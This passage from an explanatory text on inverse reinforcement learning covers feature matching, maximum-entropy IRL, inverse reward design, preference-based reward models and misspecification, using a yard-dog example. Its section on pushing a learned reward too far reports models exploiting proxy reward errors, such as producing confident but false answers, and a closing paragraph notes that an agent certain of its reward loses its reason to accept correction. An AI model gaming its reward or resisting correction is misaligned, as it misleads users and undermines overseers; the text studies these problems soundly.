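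The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. A person then picks one of the policies, or the program mixes them to match the expert's totals.

They tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program learned to imitate all five. In the "nice" style, it learned a negative weight for collisions and a preference for the right-hand lane. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the learned driver was in a collision about 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the human. The method does not test whether the driving it imitates is worth imitating.

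It also gives up part of what Ng and Russell wanted from a reward. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the expert in the same environment, but not that it has found the expert's reward. If the food moves, a dog following the wrong weights may go the wrong way. The guarantee also weakens if the expert cares about something that isn't among the features.

### Drivers who don't always take the best route

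Real demonstrators are inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that margin methods run into trouble when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Feature matching has its own ambiguity, because many different mixtures of routes can have the same totals. They proposed matching the totals while assuming as little else as possible. In an environment without chance, this gives each path ζ (zeta) the probability

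P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, θ (theta) holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax again, applied to whole paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. To find the weights, the program compares the feature totals it observes with those its current weights predict, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. If the dog spends more time on the grass than predicted, the weight for grass goes up.

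Suppose a dog can walk home by the path or across the grass, and takes the path three times out of four. The reward for the path must then be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, because e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + 1) is about 0.75. If we assumed that every walk was optimal, the two routes would need to have equal rewards, and we would miss the dog's preference for the path.

Ziebart and colleagues tried to infer the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using satellite tracking data from more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and the program described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They tested it on 7,403 trips that weren't in its training data, giving it only the start and the destination. Its predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one on 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6%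 for a margin method and 43.1% for a program that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The drivers' past routes therefore helped predict new ones, though the program still got many trips wrong. It could also misinterpret the reason for a choice. If a driver took a side street because it had good coffee, the program would have inferred a preference for side streets.

### Learned rewards in robots and language models

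Newer methods replace the list of features with a neural network, or learn the policy and the reward together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes one such method. It adjusts the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the learner's own attempts, trains the learner to raise its score, and repeats the two steps.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply the idea to language models but limit the reward to a short list of features so that people can read it. The learned reward improved a model's answers both when it was used to choose among them and when it was used to train the model further, even if the model had already trained on demonstrations in the ordinary way. *rePIRL* (2026) uses expert solutions alone, without step labels, to learn how to score each step of a model's reasoning.

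In robotics, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to improve the prompt of a vision-language model that checks whether a robot has put a lid on a pot. With the original prompt, the model often counted failed attempts as successes. A real robot trained with the improved prompt succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-written test of success. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original prompt. *RoboReward* (2026) offers a benchmark for models that score attempts at many tasks by many kinds of robot.

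A reward learned from expert demonstrations can be unreliable early in training, when a learner needs it most, because experts rarely make the mistakes that an untrained robot makes. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that learns the reward from the robot's own successes and failures. It estimates the chance of success at each moment with a temporal-difference update, much as the yard dog learns the value of tile 3 from tile 4. Training with these rewards raised success rates on real robots by 20% to 26%, and by 35% to 36% in unfamiliar conditions. But the method needs a record of whether each attempt succeeded, so somebody still has to define success.

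### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who do write a reward usually have particular situations in mind. Suppose an owner wants a robot to fetch the post quickly and gives it −1 for every move. This works well when the owner tests it in a dry yard. Later the yard has a pond, and wading through it would save two moves. The reward function has no extra penalty for water, so a robot that takes it literally will wade in.

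In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as a clue to what the owner wants. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, test yard) × P(true)

The first factor on the right is the chance that an owner with those wishes would have written that reward. The method assumes this chance is higher when a robot trained on the written reward does what the owner wants in the test yard.

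Suppose the robot thinks water is equally likely to be harmless or to do 10 points of damage. The test yard had no water, so the owner would have written the same reward either way, and the chances stay at one half. Wading saves 2 points but loses 5 on average, so the robot goes round the water.

If the test yard did have a pond and the owner still set no penalty for water, the robot can infer more from the omission. An owner who feared water damage would have lost 8 points by leaving out the penalty, while one who didn't would have gained 2. With a softmax over the two possible rewards, the first owner would leave out the penalty about 0.03% of the time and the second 88% of the time. The chance that water is harmful falls to about 1 in 2,600, so the robot enters the water.

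This protects the owner only if the robot can detect that the pond is something new. If its camera can't distinguish shallow water from wet paving, it has no reason to treat its reward as uncertain. Very broad uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that treats every new object as possibly dangerous may never fetch the post.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often say which of two results is better even if they can't demonstrate the task themselves. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

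P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people watch pairs of videos of a dog greeting a visitor, and prefer a calm greeting to jumping 80% of the time. The reward for the calm greeting must then be higher than the reward for jumping by ln 4, or about 1.39. If they also prefer jumping to barking 80% of the time, the reward gap between the calm greeting and barking is 2.77. The model therefore predicts they will prefer the calm greeting to barking 94% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two.

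To train a reward model, the program raises the score of the option the person chose and lowers the score of the other, in proportion to how surprising the choice was. If both videos start at 0, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. With a step size of 1, one vote for the calm greeting moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises its predicted chance to 73%. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, so each comparison also changes the scores of similar options.

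This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning where the observed behaviour is a person's choice, and it has some of the same ambiguities. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices. The formula also can't distinguish a group where everyone slightly prefers the calm greeting from one where four people in five strongly prefer it and the fifth strongly prefers jumping. A dog trained on the result would treat both groups of visitors the same.

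### Pushing a learned reward too far

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. The paper also explains why such training can go too far. A reward model learns from comparisons of one set of answers, but training on its scores changes the trained model's answers. The more they change, the more often the reward model has to score kinds of answer it has never seen.

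In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Because they couldn't ask people to judge every answer, they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained proxy reward models on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance, then fell even as the proxy score kept rising.

How far training can safely go depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit of roughly

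gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

K measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, σ (sigma) is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is above log(pM), further training can't raise the limit, and the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.7σ and 300,000 allow 5.0σ, so 300 times as much data raises the limit by only 35%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The comparisons came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people, whose preferences may be less consistent.

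Other kinds of learned judge can lead to the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a reward based on a checklist. On a separate, harder test, its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

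A wrong reward doesn't always cause a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Errors do harm when they raise the scores of answers that training can produce more of, such as confident but false ones. Developers can collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

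### Mistaking the demonstrator

All these methods need an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't supply that assumption. For example, the dog that always walks home may like being home and choose well, hate being home and always choose the worst action available, or want nothing and walk home purely from habit.

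Moving the food doesn't help tell the first two explanations apart. A dog that likes food and always does what best satisfies its preferences will make the same moves in every yard as a dog that hates food just as much and always does what least satisfies its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because "always does the worst thing" is about as short a description as "always does the best thing".

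The same behaviour could come from a dog that chooses well or from a dog that wants something else and always gets things wrong. We rule out the second explanation because of what we already assume about dogs. Researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from some random mistakes. This works better for a taxi driver who occasionally misses a turn than for a person who always errs in the same direction.

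An observer who misjudges a dog's impatience can infer the wrong reward. The neighbour at the left-hand fence offers the yard dog a crust worth 0.3, and there is a treat worth 1 behind the door. From tile 1, the dog can get the crust in one move or the treat in four. If its γ is 0.5, the treat is worth only 0.125 to it from there, so it takes the crust. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 thinks the treat was worth 0.729 of its full value, and concludes that the dog likes a crust at least 73% as much as a treat, when the true figure is 30%.

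Some mistakes do less damage. In the example of the two ways home, an observer who thinks the dog's choices are twice as random as they really are would infer a gap of 2.2 between the path and the grass instead of 1.1, but would still know that the dog prefers the path. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a mathematical framework and use it to work out which wrong assumptions each of the standard models of behaviour can tolerate.

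Rewards can also be inferred from imperfect demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several of them and infers a set of possible rewards instead of a single one. In one experiment, a language model was trained to solve arithmetic questions using up to five calls to simple tools, such as "add" and "divide". According to the paper, learned rewards can still inherit the demonstrators' biases and systematic errors.

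### Moving the food on purpose

If we accept that dogs mostly pursue what they like, seeing them in varied situations helps a great deal in working out what that is. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that does a series of different tasks for a person. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The goal is to keep the number of surprises low. Each demonstration rules out rewards that fitted all the earlier tasks, but even one surprise could be serious if the task is dangerous.

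An observer can also choose the situations, and the best are those where the remaining explanations lead to different predictions. Moving the dog's food from the kitchen to the hall wouldn't help tell the three explanations apart, because the dog would still go indoors under all of them. Moving it to tile 1 would distinguish the explanation that the dog likes food from the other two.

Ramachandran and Amir's (2007) Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning can combine the results of such tests. It gives each candidate reward a probability and updates these probabilities after each observation. Suppose the three explanations for the dog's behaviour start out equally likely, and the dog takes the most rewarding action in 90% of tests. If the owner moves the food to tile 1 and the dog goes left, the probability that it likes the food rises from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%.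 If the dog goes left again when the owner repeats the test, the probability rises to 98%.

An agent that remains uncertain about the reward can ask before doing something irreversible. It also has a reason to accept correction, since a shout of "no" is evidence about what the owner wants. But it loses this reason once it becomes sure of the reward, and it can become sure of the wrong one if the true reward was never among the candidates.

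Suppose the dog minds only thunder. During a stormy week, the owner puts the food on tile 1, sits there too, and sees the dog go indoors three times. Under the same 90% assumption, a program limited to the three original explanations now assigns a 99.7% probability to the dog disliking the yard. On the first dry afternoon, the program calls the dog in from tile 2, even though the dog is content there, asleep in the sun.
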